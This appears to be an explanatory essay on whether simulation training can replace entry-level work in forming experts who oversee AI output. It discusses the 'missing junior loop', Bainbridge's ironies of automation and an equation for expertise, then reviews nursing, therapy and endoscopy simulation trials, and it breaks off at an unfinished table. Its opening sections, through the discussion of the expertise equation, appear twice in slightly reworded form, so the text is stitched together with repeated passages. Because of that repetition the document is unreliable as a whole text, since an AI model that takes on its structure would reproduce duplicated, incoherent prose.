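# Can Simulated Practice Produce Experts Capable of Overseeing AI?

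## How expert overseers are formed and why AI threatens the supply

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems produce and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. An overseer might be a senior engineer reading code that an AI agent wrote, or a doctor deciding whether to accept an AI system's reading of a scan. Overseers must know the work well enough to notice mistakes, and in most professions people have learned the work by doing it, starting with the simple parts. AI systems now do a growing share of those parts. If beginners no longer do them, future overseers will have to practice some other way. The usual proposal is simulation, in which trainees work on artificial or replayed cases that affect no real patient, machine or client. Pilots, nurses, surgeons and reactor operators already train partly this way.

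### From doing a task to judging it

A new software engineer spends her first months on minor bug fixes and routine features. When she changes a line and something unrelated breaks, a senior colleague explains why. After a few hundred such episodes, she has a feel for which changes are dangerous, and colleagues start asking her to review theirs, even though nobody taught her reviewing as a separate subject.

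Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, argue that generative AI is taking over the first stage of this path because senior engineers now give AI tools the small jobs they used to give juniors. They interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. The sample was small and drawn from their own networks, and none of the juniors had started work yet, so the interviews suggest a plausible mechanism but don't measure lost skill.

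In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) calls the work at the start of the engineer's path *execution* and the work at the end *evaluation*. Execution produces a first-pass output, such as by writing code, drafting a report or carrying out a procedure. Evaluation judges whether that output is correct and fit for use. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Complex surgery counts as execution, while even a routine check of a document against a fixed standard counts as evaluation.

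Gan's model also assumes that people acquire much of their skill at evaluation by practising execution, and most of the worry about future overseers rests on this assumption. If it is right, AI execution causes two problems at different times. The immediate problem is that output grows faster than reviewers can check it. Suppose software can check 20% of outputs mechanically and human reviewers have time for half of the rest, so 60% are checked. If AI doubles the number of outputs and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share falls to 40%. The second problem, a loss of new reviewers, appears much later. A firm that stops hiring juniors today keeps its present seniors, and their number does not change until the missing cohort would have reached seniority. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that the senior stock then shrinks by 3.3% a year without new entrants, and half of the eventual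 decline has occurred about two decades after that point. A healthy number of senior staff in 2026 is therefore no evidence that the future supply is safe.

Gan treats the prediction as untested. Any model in which juniors grow into seniors would predict a fall in the *number* of seniors. Only a fall in skill *per senior* would show that the lost practice itself mattered, and data ending in 2025 cannot show such a fall. Yu and Moon rely on research by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, who found that learners who first struggle with an unfamiliar problem and fail understand the material better than learners who get the instruction first. This is decent support for the value of struggle but weaker support for the need for real jobs, since a learner can also struggle with a set exercise. To that extent, the finding helps the case for simulation.

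In a milder scenario, which Rost and Stephany (2026) call "seniorisation" in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, firms keep their entry-level posts but fill them with judgement and problem-solving, so that juniors practise evaluation directly. They cite a study of software vacancies in which the remaining junior posts required more experience than before. This only moves the training problem, because someone still has to give juniors that experience before they are hired.

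### Operators living off old skills

The worry is older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where automatic controllers had taken over normal operation and human operators remained to monitor them and step in when something went wrong.

In her account of manual control, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. When he has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and he needs to take unusual actions that require more skill than average.

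Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and according to Bainbridge this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Operators taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand or remember much of it. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

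Bainbridge raised this as a concern, and her five-page paper contains no data on a second generation of operators. But her reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. The people who now review AI-written code or AI-drafted contracts mostly learned before the tools existed, and good oversight today may owe a lot to training that has since stopped. Her point covers two kinds of loss that are easy to confuse. *Deskilling* happens to the former manual operator, who loses a skill because a machine does the task, whereas his successor never forms the skill.

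Her preferred remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that was ruled out, she wrote, they must have simulator practice. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

### An equation for expertise

More than forty years later, three economists have made a much more confident case for simulation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human capacity to verify AI output to become the main constraint on the economy. They call the loss of entry-level practice the "missing junior loop". Their answer is that AI can generate realistic scenarios and personal coaching, "effectively replacing the missing junior loop with compressed, risk-free training environments". The argument rests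 on an equation for how expertise grows:

growth of expertise = δ × (education)^γ × (real work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × expertise

- *Expertise* is the stock of experience a person brings to checking work, including a sense for cases outside the usual pattern. The left side is its change over time.
- *δ* is a scale factor: how quickly study and practice together turn into expertise.
- *Education* is time spent on theory, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is its weight against practice. Theoretical physics has a high γ. Entrepreneurship, which people learn mostly by doing, has a low one.
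- *Real work* is time spent on execution, the quantity that automation pushes towards zero.
- *σ*, the substitution rate, is the value of an hour of simulated practice relative to an hour of real work. It runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good). Catalini and colleagues call it a fidelity parameter.
- *d* is the rate at which expertise fades.

Practice can come from real work or simulation, and the two add together. Education multiplies their total, so neither education nor practice builds any expertise without the other.

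Expertise stops changing when it reaches (δ/d) × (education)^γ × (real work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ). If γ is 0.3, education stays the same, and real work falls from 1 to 0 and is replaced by 0.5 units of simulation at σ = 0.6, effective practice drops from 1 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Expertise then settles at 0.3^0.7, or about 43%, of its old level. This percentage doesn't depend on δ or d, but the speed of the drop depends on d. At d = 0.1 a year, half of the drop takes about seven years.

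Other mixes, with γ still at 0.3, come out as follows.

| Real work | Simulated practice | σ | Expertise in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 86% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 100% |

Teaching more theory is a poor way to close the gap. If expertise falls to 43% of its old level, education would have to rise almost seventeenfold to restore it. In the model, the cost of verifying a task is inversely proportional to expertise, so an overseer with 43% of the old expertise costs about 2.3 times as much per check at the same wage.

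Almost everything here depends on σ, but Catalini and colleagues assume its value, as they do for d. Neither number comes from a trial or a training record, although researchers have measured how fast particular skills fade. The equation also holds σ constant, so an hour in a simulator is worth the same whether it is a trainee's first or thousandth, and whether the trainee also does real work or never will. The second assumption seems more doubtful to me. Trainees may well need real cases to understand simulated ones, and we cannot infer from a trial in which simulation replaces half of the real work what happens when it replaces all of it.

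## How expert overseers are formed and why AI threatens the supply

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what AI systems produce and reject or correct it when it is wrong. An overseer might be a senior engineer reading code that an AI agent wrote, or a doctor deciding whether to accept an AI system's reading of a scan. Overseers must know the work well enough to notice mistakes, and in most professions people have learned the work by doing it, starting with the simple parts. AI systems now do a growing share of those simple parts. If beginners no longer do them, future overseers will need to practice elsewhere. The usual proposal is simulation, in which trainees work on artificial or replayed cases whose outcomes affect no real patient, machine or client. Pilots, nurses, surgeons and reactor operators already train partly this way.

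### From doing a task to judging it

A new software engineer spends her first months on minor bug fixes and routine features. When a line she changes breaks something unrelated, a senior colleague explains why. After a few hundred such episodes, she has a sense of which changes are dangerous, and colleagues start asking her to review theirs, even though nobody taught her reviewing as a separate subject.

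Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, argue that generative AI is taking over the first stage of this path, because senior engineers now give an AI tool the small jobs they used to give juniors. They interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. They recruited this small sample from their own networks, and none of the students or graduates had started work yet, so the interviews suggest a plausible mechanism but don't measure lost skill.

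In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) names the two ends of the engineer's path. *Execution* produces a first-pass output, such as by writing code, drafting a report or carrying out a procedure. *Evaluation* judges whether that output is correct and fit for use. The distinction has little to do with how difficult or routine the work is. Complex surgery counts as execution, and routinely checking a document against a fixed standard counts as evaluation.

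Gan's model adds the assumption that people acquire much of their skill at evaluation by practising execution. Most of the worry about future overseers rests on this assumption. If it is right, AI execution causes problems at two different times. The immediate problem is that there is more output to review. Suppose software can check 20% of outputs and human reviewers have time for half of the rest, so 60% are checked. If AI doubles the number of outputs and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share falls to 40%. The loss of new reviewers comes much later. A firm that stops hiring juniors today keeps its present seniors, and their number does not change until the missing cohort would have reached seniority. In Gan's illustrative scenario, in which 3.3% of the senior stock drops out each year, half of the eventual decline arrives about two decades after that point. A healthy number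 of senior staff in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the supply is safe.

Gan treats the prediction as untested. A fall in the *number* of seniors would follow from any model in which juniors grow into seniors. Only a fall in skill *per senior* would show that the lost practice itself mattered, and data ending in 2025 cannot show that. To support the assumption, Yu and Moon cite research by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, who found that learners who first struggle with an unfamiliar problem and fail understand the material better than learners who get the instruction first. This is decent evidence for the value of struggle but weaker evidence for the need for real jobs, since a learner can also struggle with a set exercise. To that extent, the finding supports the case for simulation.

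In a milder scenario, which Rost and Stephany (2026) call "seniorisation" in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, firms keep entry-level posts but build them around judgement and problem-solving, so juniors practise evaluation directly. They cite a study of software vacancies in which the remaining junior posts required more experience than before. This may only shift the problem, because someone still has to provide that experience.

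### Operators living off old skills

The worry is older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants and flight decks, where automatic controllers had taken over normal operation and the human operator stayed on to watch and step in when something failed.

She argues that an experienced operator controlling a process by hand can move it to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When he has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, the situation calls for unusual actions, and he needs more skill than average.

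Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and according to Bainbridge, such knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Operators taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations to have.

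Bainbridge raised this as a concern, and her five-page paper contains no data on a second generation of operators. But her reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. Many of the people who now review AI-written code or AI-drafted contracts learned before the tools existed, so good oversight today may depend heavily on a kind of training that is disappearing. Her argument covers two losses that are easy to confuse. *Deskilling* happens to former manual operators, who lose a skill because a machine does the task, while their successors never develop the skill.

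She first suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If that was impossible, she wrote, they must practice on a simulator. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

### An equation for expertise

More than forty years later, three economists have made a much more confident case for simulation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the human capacity to verify AI output to become the binding constraint on growth. They call the loss of entry-level practice the "missing junior loop". Their answer is that AI can generate realistic scenarios and personal coaching, "effectively replacing the missing junior loop with compressed, risk-free training environments". Behind this stands an equation for how expertise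 grows:

growth of expertise = δ × (education)^γ × (real work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × expertise

- *Expertise* is the stock of experience a person brings to checking work, including a sense for cases outside the usual pattern. The left side is its change over time.
- *δ* is a scale factor: how quickly study and practice together turn into expertise.
- *Education* is time spent on theory, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is its weight against practice. Theoretical physics has a high γ. Entrepreneurship, which people learn mostly by doing, has a low one.
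- *Real work* is time spent on execution, the quantity that automation pushes towards zero.
- *σ*, the substitution rate, is the value of an hour of simulated practice relative to an hour of real work. It runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (just as good). Catalini and colleagues call it a fidelity parameter.
- *d* is the rate at which expertise fades.

Expertise depends on education multiplied by practice, where practice is the sum of real work and simulation. Without either kind of practice, no amount of theory builds expertise.

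Expertise stops changing when it reaches (δ/d) × (education)^γ × (real work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ). If γ is 0.3, education stays the same, and real work falls from 1 to 0 and is replaced by 0.5 units of simulated practice at σ = 0.6, effective practice drops from 1 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Expertise then settles at 0.3^0.7, or about 43%, of its old level. δ and d cancel out of this comparison, but d still determines how fast expertise falls. At d = 0.1 a year, the first half of the decline takes about seven years.

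Other mixes, with γ still at 0.3, come out as follows.

| Real work | Simulated practice | σ | Expertise in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 86% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 100% |

More theory is a poor way to close the gap. In the 43% case, education would have to rise almost seventeenfold to restore expertise to its old level. In the model, the cost of verifying a task is inversely proportional to expertise, so each check by an overseer at 43% costs about 2.3 times as much at the same wage.

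Almost everything here depends on σ, whose value Catalini and colleagues assume. They also assume the value of d, although researchers in other fields have measured how fast particular skills fade. The equation holds σ constant, so the first hour in a simulator counts as much as the thousandth, and an hour counts as much for a trainee who will never do real work as for one who does it every afternoon. The second implication looks especially doubtful. Trainees may well need real cases to understand simulated ones, and a trial in which simulation replaces half of the real work cannot show what happens when it replaces all of it.

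The paper's text also makes a stronger claim than its equation supports. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) repeats the claim that practice with AI could compress years of work experience into months. Compressing three years into six months would require a σ of about 6, but the equation caps σ at 1. AI coaching might instead raise δ, the speed of learning, but that is a separate assumption that also needs evidence.

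Later in the paper, Catalini and colleagues use a simpler version of the equation that drops σ and counts each unit of simulation as a full unit of real work. They derive a minimum-simulation rule from it: simulated practice must at least replace the expertise that fades at the target level, minus what real work already replaces. Under this rule, a trainee who loses one unit of real work needs one unit of simulation. But if σ is 0.6, the fuller equation puts that trainee at 70% of the old level, even though the rule is satisfied. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, liked the paper's ideas but suspected that its economic theory was there more for show than for support. That suspicion seems fair here, because the equation is useful for stating the question, but answering it requires measuring σ.

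### Is entry-level work disappearing?

The best-known evidence that junior employment is weakening comes from payroll records held by the US company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that after late 2022 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% relative to their peers in less exposed ones. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, puts the simple gap at 19%, up from 15% in the data to July 2025. The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with no matching rise in departures, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The economists call the pattern descriptive and do not firmly attribute it to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

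Gan looked for a similar effect in a US household survey, comparing workers aged 22 to 30 with those aged 35 to 64, and found none. But the test covers only people already in the labour force and measures whether they have a job. It misses hiring and graduates who never get into an occupation, which is where the change appears in the payroll data.

The most serious rival explanation is remote work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both enter the same regression, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to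 statistical insignificance. Lambert and Schindler propose that remote juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes them a worse investment. The timing also supports their explanation, since the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work and is now below its pre-pandemic level. The two teams measure different things, and the dispute is unresolved.

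The newest evidence comes from a mid-2026 survey of hiring intentions, in which Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly varied whether the tasks were standardised or called for professional judgement. When the tasks called for judgement, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors over the next two years and, to a lesser degree, their hiring of experienced staff, which the researchers had predicted would increase. If managers act on these answers, AI will first take over the standardised tasks on which beginners used to start.

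The reason graduates aren't hired matters less for the supply of overseers than for labour economics. An unhired graduate gets no practice, whether the reason is AI or remote work. Employment figures are also an imperfect proxy for time spent on execution, the quantity in the equation. An employed junior who passes every bug to an AI tool may be learning very little.

### Transfer, realism and debriefing

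Whether simulation can fill the gap depends on *transfer*, which is how much skill gained in simulation improves performance on real work. A good simulator score does not establish transfer, because trainees may only have got better at the simulator. A better test compares their later performance on real work with that of another group. Comparing them with people who had no training can show that simulation teaches something, while comparing them with people who practised on real cases provides evidence about σ. If trainees who spend 100 hours in simulation then need 60 fewer hours of real work to reach a given standard than trainees who had no simulation, σ averages 0.6 over those 100 hours.

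*Realism* is how closely a simulation resembles the real task, which is not the same as how much it teaches. Calling σ a fidelity parameter blurs this distinction, which Bainbridge had already made in 1983. She wrote that a very primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that simple pictures can train people to recognise some faults. Learning to recognise faults that appear only as changes over time requires a dynamic simulator, and learning accurate fast reactions requires a highly realistic one. She added that this recognition training is not enough to prepare people for unknown faults or for choosing what to do about them.

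*Debriefing* is the structured discussion after a simulated case in which trainees and an instructor review what happened, why people acted as they did and what they should do next time. Real work provides some feedback on its own, because the patient recovers or the program crashes, but in a simulation someone has to provide it. Many training programmes therefore combine the simulator with substantial attention from an instructor, and a trial of the two together cannot show how much the simulator contributed. An employer who buys the software without the instructor has no particular reason to expect the same result.

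## Nursing students who spent half their clinical hours in simulation

American nursing schools have struggled for years to find enough hospital placements, because more programmes compete for the same wards and some hospitals have cut the number of students they allow on a unit at once. Schools began asking state regulators whether students could spend part of their required patient hours in a simulation lab, but the regulators had little good evidence. Their umbrella body, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), ran a randomised trial, and Hayden, Smiley and colleagues (2014) published the results in *The NCSBN National Simulation Study*. The trial bears directly on σ, the value of a simulated hour relative to a real one, because students replaced real hours with simulated ones, hour for hour, throughout their clinical training.

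Twenty-three programmes applied and NCSBN chose ten, five offering two-year associate degrees and five offering bachelor's degrees. In the autumn of 2011 it randomly assigned 847 new students to three groups. The control group could spend at most 10% of its clinical hours in simulation. The second group spent 25% of its hours in simulation and the third spent 50%, across seven core courses from nursing fundamentals to mental health. Both spent the rest of their hours with patients. 666 students had completed the study by graduation in May 2013.

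### A day in the lab

One school's timetable for a simulation day ran from seven in the morning until half past three. Groups of students rotated through four cases, including a Tylenol overdose and a patient who was vomiting and in pain the day after an appendix operation. Each case took about 70 minutes: 10 for the handover report, 20 to 25 for the scenario, 10 for writing up notes and 30 for the debriefing. A computer exercise and a group discussion filled the rest of the afternoon.

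The patient might be a computerised manikin or an actor. Two students played the nurses, another might play a relative, and the others watched with their instructor before everyone joined the debriefing. A student often played the nurse only once a day, for 15 to 30 minutes. So an "hour of simulation" in this trial was mostly watching other people work and talking about what they had done. Students can also spend much of their ward time observing, which regulators had complained about before the trial.

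Each school appointed a team to run the sessions. The teams attended three training meetings and practised on volunteer students. Experienced simulation teachers checked their debriefings, and team leaders kept checking them throughout the two years. All the schools drew their cases from a shared library, with files that made the manikins behave the same way at every school. The trial therefore tested simulation and well-trained teachers together, and Hayden and colleagues believed this preparation was integral to the good results.

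### The results

At graduation the students took a standardised knowledge test, and the nurses and instructors who had supervised them on the wards rated their overall readiness from 1 to 10. The graduates then sat the national licensing exam. In the graduates' first jobs, managers or supervising nurses rated them on the same scale after six weeks, three months and six months.

| Outcome | Control | 25% group | 50% group | p | 50% group minus control (95% interval) |
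|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, % correct | 69.1 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 0.478 | +1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Passed licensing exam first time, % | 88.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 0.737 | −1.3 (−7.5 to 4.9) |
| Supervisor's rating at graduation | 8.20 | 8.29 | 8.34 | 0.688 | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.5) |
| Manager's rating, 6 weeks | 7.94 | 8.18 | 8.02 | 0.706 | +0.1 (−0.5 to 0.7) |
| Manager's rating, 3 months | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.15 | 0.511 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.2) |
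| Manager's rating, 6 months | 8.60 | 8.37 | 8.55 | 0.527 | −0.05 (−0.5 to 0.4) |

The intervals in the last column are simple calculations from the published group sizes, pass rates, averages and spreads, and are not adjusted for differences between schools.

The results for individual courses are less uniform. In both maternity and paediatric nursing, the 50% group scored about three points higher than the control group on the written test, but instructors rated it about two points lower on its final day with real patients. All four differences were statistically significant. The 50% group also got lower bedside ratings in the first course, nursing fundamentals, where its scores were almost twice as spread out as the control group's. This could mean that a minority of students struggled while most did fine. None of these gaps was large, and they had disappeared from the supervisors' ratings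 by graduation, but they are a reason not to use written tests as a stand-in for skill on real cases.

One result from the graduates' first six months of work is relevant to oversight and deserves more attention. A charge nurse runs a ward for a shift and oversees the other nurses. Among the graduates who answered the question, 20.5% of the control group had taken on charge duties, compared with 13.2% of the 25% group and 4.8% of the 50% group (p = 0.005). Hayden and colleagues advise caution because they could not control for differences between workplaces. They also made many comparisons, some of which would be significant by chance. Still, the rate fell steadily as simulation increased, and an employer's decision to put a nurse in charge may be better evidence of trust than a score on a form.

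### Why a high p-value does not establish equivalence

A p-value of 0.527 means that if the three kinds of training were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 53% of the time. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with one that matters, particularly when the groups are small.

To support a claim of equivalence, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it, as *Understanding Equivalence and Noninferiority Test* (2010) explains. A *non-inferiority* test checks only that the new method is not worse by more than the margin. If the margin is too wide, the claim of equivalence is meaningless. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, and *What to make of equivalence testing with a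 post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses the problems with choosing it afterwards.

Hayden and colleagues did not state a margin. According to NCSBN's *Simulation Study* page, the trial was "designed and powered to test the null hypothesis" of no difference. The researchers planned for 200 students per group, enough for a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, or about half a point on the ten-point rating. But only 35 control graduates and 51 from the 50% group had usable manager ratings at six weeks, which reduced the chance of detecting the same difference to a little better than one in three.

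Half a point can also serve as a margin, though statisticians advise against choosing a margin after seeing the results. By that standard, the supervisors' ratings at graduation pass, because the interval runs from 0.2 below the control group to just under 0.5 above it. The managers' ratings at three months fail, because the 50% group could be 0.7 points worse. Hayden and colleagues describe the licensing pass rates as "statistically equivalent", but the interval includes a pass rate 7.5 percentage points below the control group's, a gap few nursing schools would ignore. The knowledge test is the most reassuring result, because even at the bottom of its interval the 50% group is only half a point behind.

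### Dropouts and generous ratings

In the 50% group, 74% of students finished the study, compared with 81% of the control group. The main reason for the gap was that 31 students in the 50% group no longer wished to take part, compared with seven in the control group. Course failures don't explain it, since 19 students failed a course in the 50% group and 25 did in the control group. Perhaps the students who withdrew disliked simulation because they were learning little from it, in which case the averages overstate how well it worked. Of all the students originally assigned to each group, about 64% of the 50% group and 71% of the control group are recorded as passing the licensing exam on their first attempt. This comparison is too harsh on simulation, because students who left the study could still qualify as nurses, but it gives an idea of how much the missing students could matter.

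The ratings are also incomplete. Supervisors gave an overall rating for only 459 of the 666 students who finished. At some schools, students had to give the survey to their supervisors themselves, and all graduates had to forward the later surveys to their managers. Hayden and colleagues acknowledge that weaker students may not have passed the surveys on.

Those who were rated mostly scored very well. On the final ward day of each course, instructors marked students in every group competent on an average of at least 94% of the items. At graduation, supervisors' average scores on the more detailed scales were above 5 out of 6. Such scales can identify an unsafe nurse but are poor at separating an adequate nurse from an excellent one, and an overseer's value may lie in that difference. In trials of a single procedure, examiners can at least score each step. The managers' survey included two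 questions about errors, but the published results don't give the answers.

The raters also knew which group each student belonged to, which could have biased their ratings in either direction. Some students reported hearing from ward nurses that hands-on experience was the better way to learn, so the raters could have been biased against simulation.

### Every group kept at least half of its ward hours

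The biggest obstacle to estimating σ from this trial is that it had no group of students whose ward hours were halved with nothing put in their place. Without that comparison, the similar results could mean that a simulated hour is worth about as much as a ward hour, or that half the usual ward hours are enough to earn a rating of 8 out of 10. In the second case, σ could be close to zero and the table would look much the same.

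NCSBN tried to guard against this. Smiley (2024), in *Simulation in Nursing Education*, recalled that it had picked programmes in the middle of the range, with roughly 600 to 800 clinical hours, so that any harm from simulation could show up in the results. That makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The remaining ward hours may also have made the simulated ones more useful. A student who practised on a manikin could look after a real patient the same week and find out what she had misunderstood. About a third of the finishers also worked as nursing aides at some point during the study, which gave them patient contact beyond their clinical hours. And by the time of the managers' last ratings, everyone had worked as a nurse for six months. A software graduate whom no firm hires, because AI does the junior work, has none of this experience, so simulation would have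 to replace both the real work during training and the first job.

There is little direct evidence on replacing more than 50% of clinical hours with simulation. Hayden and colleagues cite a pilot by Schlairet and Fenster, who replaced none, 30%, 50% or 70% of the clinical time in a single introductory course. They found no differences in knowledge or critical thinking, but the groups were small, so failing to detect a difference is even weaker evidence of equivalence than it was in the NCSBN trial.

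### Therapy trials that set a margin

Two Australian trials had a better statistical design, though they replaced less of the real work. Watson, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Can simulation replace part of clinical time?*, studied 370 physiotherapy students from six universities on four-week placements with patients who had muscle and joint problems. In one trial, the simulation group spent the first week in simulation and the other three with patients. In the other, the simulation group also spent one week in simulation, but spread it over the first two weeks, alongside work with patients. The comparison groups spent all four weeks with patients.

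In the final week, examiners who did not know which training a student had received watched each student in two clinical examinations. The largest acceptable difference between the groups was 0.4 points on a standard competence scale. The confidence intervals for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.17 in the first trial and from −0.11 to 0.16 in the second, so both intervals lay within half that limit. This is good evidence that a week of simulation can replace one week in four of this kind of placement. However, the examinations took place at the end of the placement, so they cannot show whether the groups were still equally competent a year later. A second pair of trials, in heart and lung physiotherapy, also replaced one week with simulation and found no significant difference in competence.

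In occupational therapy, *Simulated versus traditional occupational therapy placements*, by Imms, Froude and colleagues, replaced an entire 40-hour placement with simulation. The study randomised 570 students near the start of their professional training. Those in the simulated placement worked in small teams with actors as clients, supervised by practising therapists. On a written exam marked by blinded examiners, the groups differed by 1.85 percentage points, with an interval reaching 3.24. Imms and colleagues had set seven points as the smallest difference that would matter. Every student in both groups passed the placement, so the pass rate is of little use for comparing them. The 40 hours were only 4% of the 1,000 that Australian occupational therapy students must complete. *Simulation can replace part of speech-language pathology placement time*, by Baldac, Cardell and colleagues, replaced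 an average of 20% of placement time and reached the conclusion in its title.

These trials make it hard to argue that simulation is generally a poor substitute. But the students in all of them also worked with real patients, either in the same placement or in later ones.

### Students trained during the pandemic

In 2020 and 2021 hospitals turned away many students, which might have provided the missing test of much larger cuts. More than 15 US jurisdictions issued statements or emergency orders on simulation, and six nursing boards lifted or changed their caps on it, but schools seem to have made little use of this freedom. Martin (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Nursing Education*, studied more than 1,100 students in 51 programmes across 27 states. In the discussion after Smiley's talk, the researcher who had presented the pandemic study said that even at the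 peak, the 75th percentile for simulation was often around 30%. This means that three-quarters of programmes were often at or below that level, which is well within the range that NCSBN had already tested.

In *Ramifications of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Nursing Students' Transition to Practice*, Phillips, Dzurec and colleagues (2023) asked clinical teachers to compare final-year students with graduates of earlier years. The teachers described wide-ranging effects on the move into practice. Blaming simulation for these effects would be a mistake, because the students also lived through a pandemic, lost ordinary classes and started work in overstretched hospitals. Teachers who knew what the students had missed may also have been looking for weaknesses.

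Longer simulated placements existed before the pandemic. *Observational Study Exploring the Efficacy and Effectiveness of a New Model* describes one that Curtin University in Australia ran for physiotherapy students as part of a national project between 2013 and 2015. Students spent 18 days with actors playing patients, six days in each of the three core areas of practice, and each tutor supervised four students. The placement focused more on history-taking, rapport, teamwork and time management than on physiotherapy skills. The university treated it as preparation for real placements, not as a replacement for them.

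### What regulators now allow

The trial quickly changed the rules on simulation. According to Smiley, 21 of 60 US jurisdictions specifically regulated simulation in registered nursing programmes in 2014, and 41 did by 2022. The number that capped simulation at 50% of clinical hours rose from one to 23, while the number that allowed none fell from five to one. Jurisdictions without a regulation may still restrict simulation, since some boards approve it case by case. New York had no rule in 2022, but *Using Nursing Simulation to Replace Prelicensure Clinical Hours by U.S. State* (2023) reports that its governor signed a bill on the subject in 2023.

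The model rule that NCSBN offers to state boards lets a programme replace up to 50% of its clinical hours with simulation if it has suitable facilities, a lasting budget, teachers with initial and ongoing training in simulation, and a written method for debriefing every session. NCSBN notes that it has no evidence on programmes with fewer than 600 clinical hours. The limit is 50% because that was the largest share the trial tested, and nobody has shown whether training gets worse above it.

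Other limits on simulation are tighter. Australian occupational therapy students may count up to 200 hours of simulation towards their 1,000. *Empowering future nurses* notes, in describing Norway's curriculum, that European Union standards instead set a share for practice, with about half of a nursing degree spent in clinical placements.

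## Endoscopy and surgery: simulators compared with supervised patients

The nursing trials tested a whole education, which is hard to score. A single medical procedure is easier to study, because an examiner can watch all of it and the trainee either finishes without help or doesn't. Researchers have run dozens of trials of simulators for such procedures. Most of them don't test whether simulation can replace patients, because they make one of three different comparisons:

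- *Simulator versus no training.* One group practises on a simulator and the other doesn't practise at all. If the simulator group does better, the simulator teaches something.
- *Simulator added to patient training.* Both groups learn on patients, and one also gets simulator practice. If that group does better, extra practice helps, though the same hours spent on something else might have helped too.
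- *Simulator instead of patient training.* One group practises on a simulator while the other practises on patients under supervision.

Only trials of simulators *instead of* patients bear on σ, and they are also the rarest.

### Endoscopy: better than nothing, perhaps worse than patients

In gastrointestinal endoscopy, a doctor or nurse steers a camera on a flexible tube through the stomach or bowel. Beginners traditionally learn on patients while an experienced endoscopist supervises. On a virtual-reality simulator, they handle a physical endoscope while a computer generates what they see.

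Cochrane's *Can virtual reality simulation training supplement and/or replace early patient-based training*, a systematic review updated in 2025, covers 20 trials that tested a total of 500 trainees on real patients. Ten trials compared simulator training with no training, five compared it with training on patients, and the rest compared different kinds of simulation.

| Outcome on real patients | Simulator versus no training | Simulator instead of patients |
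|---|---|---|
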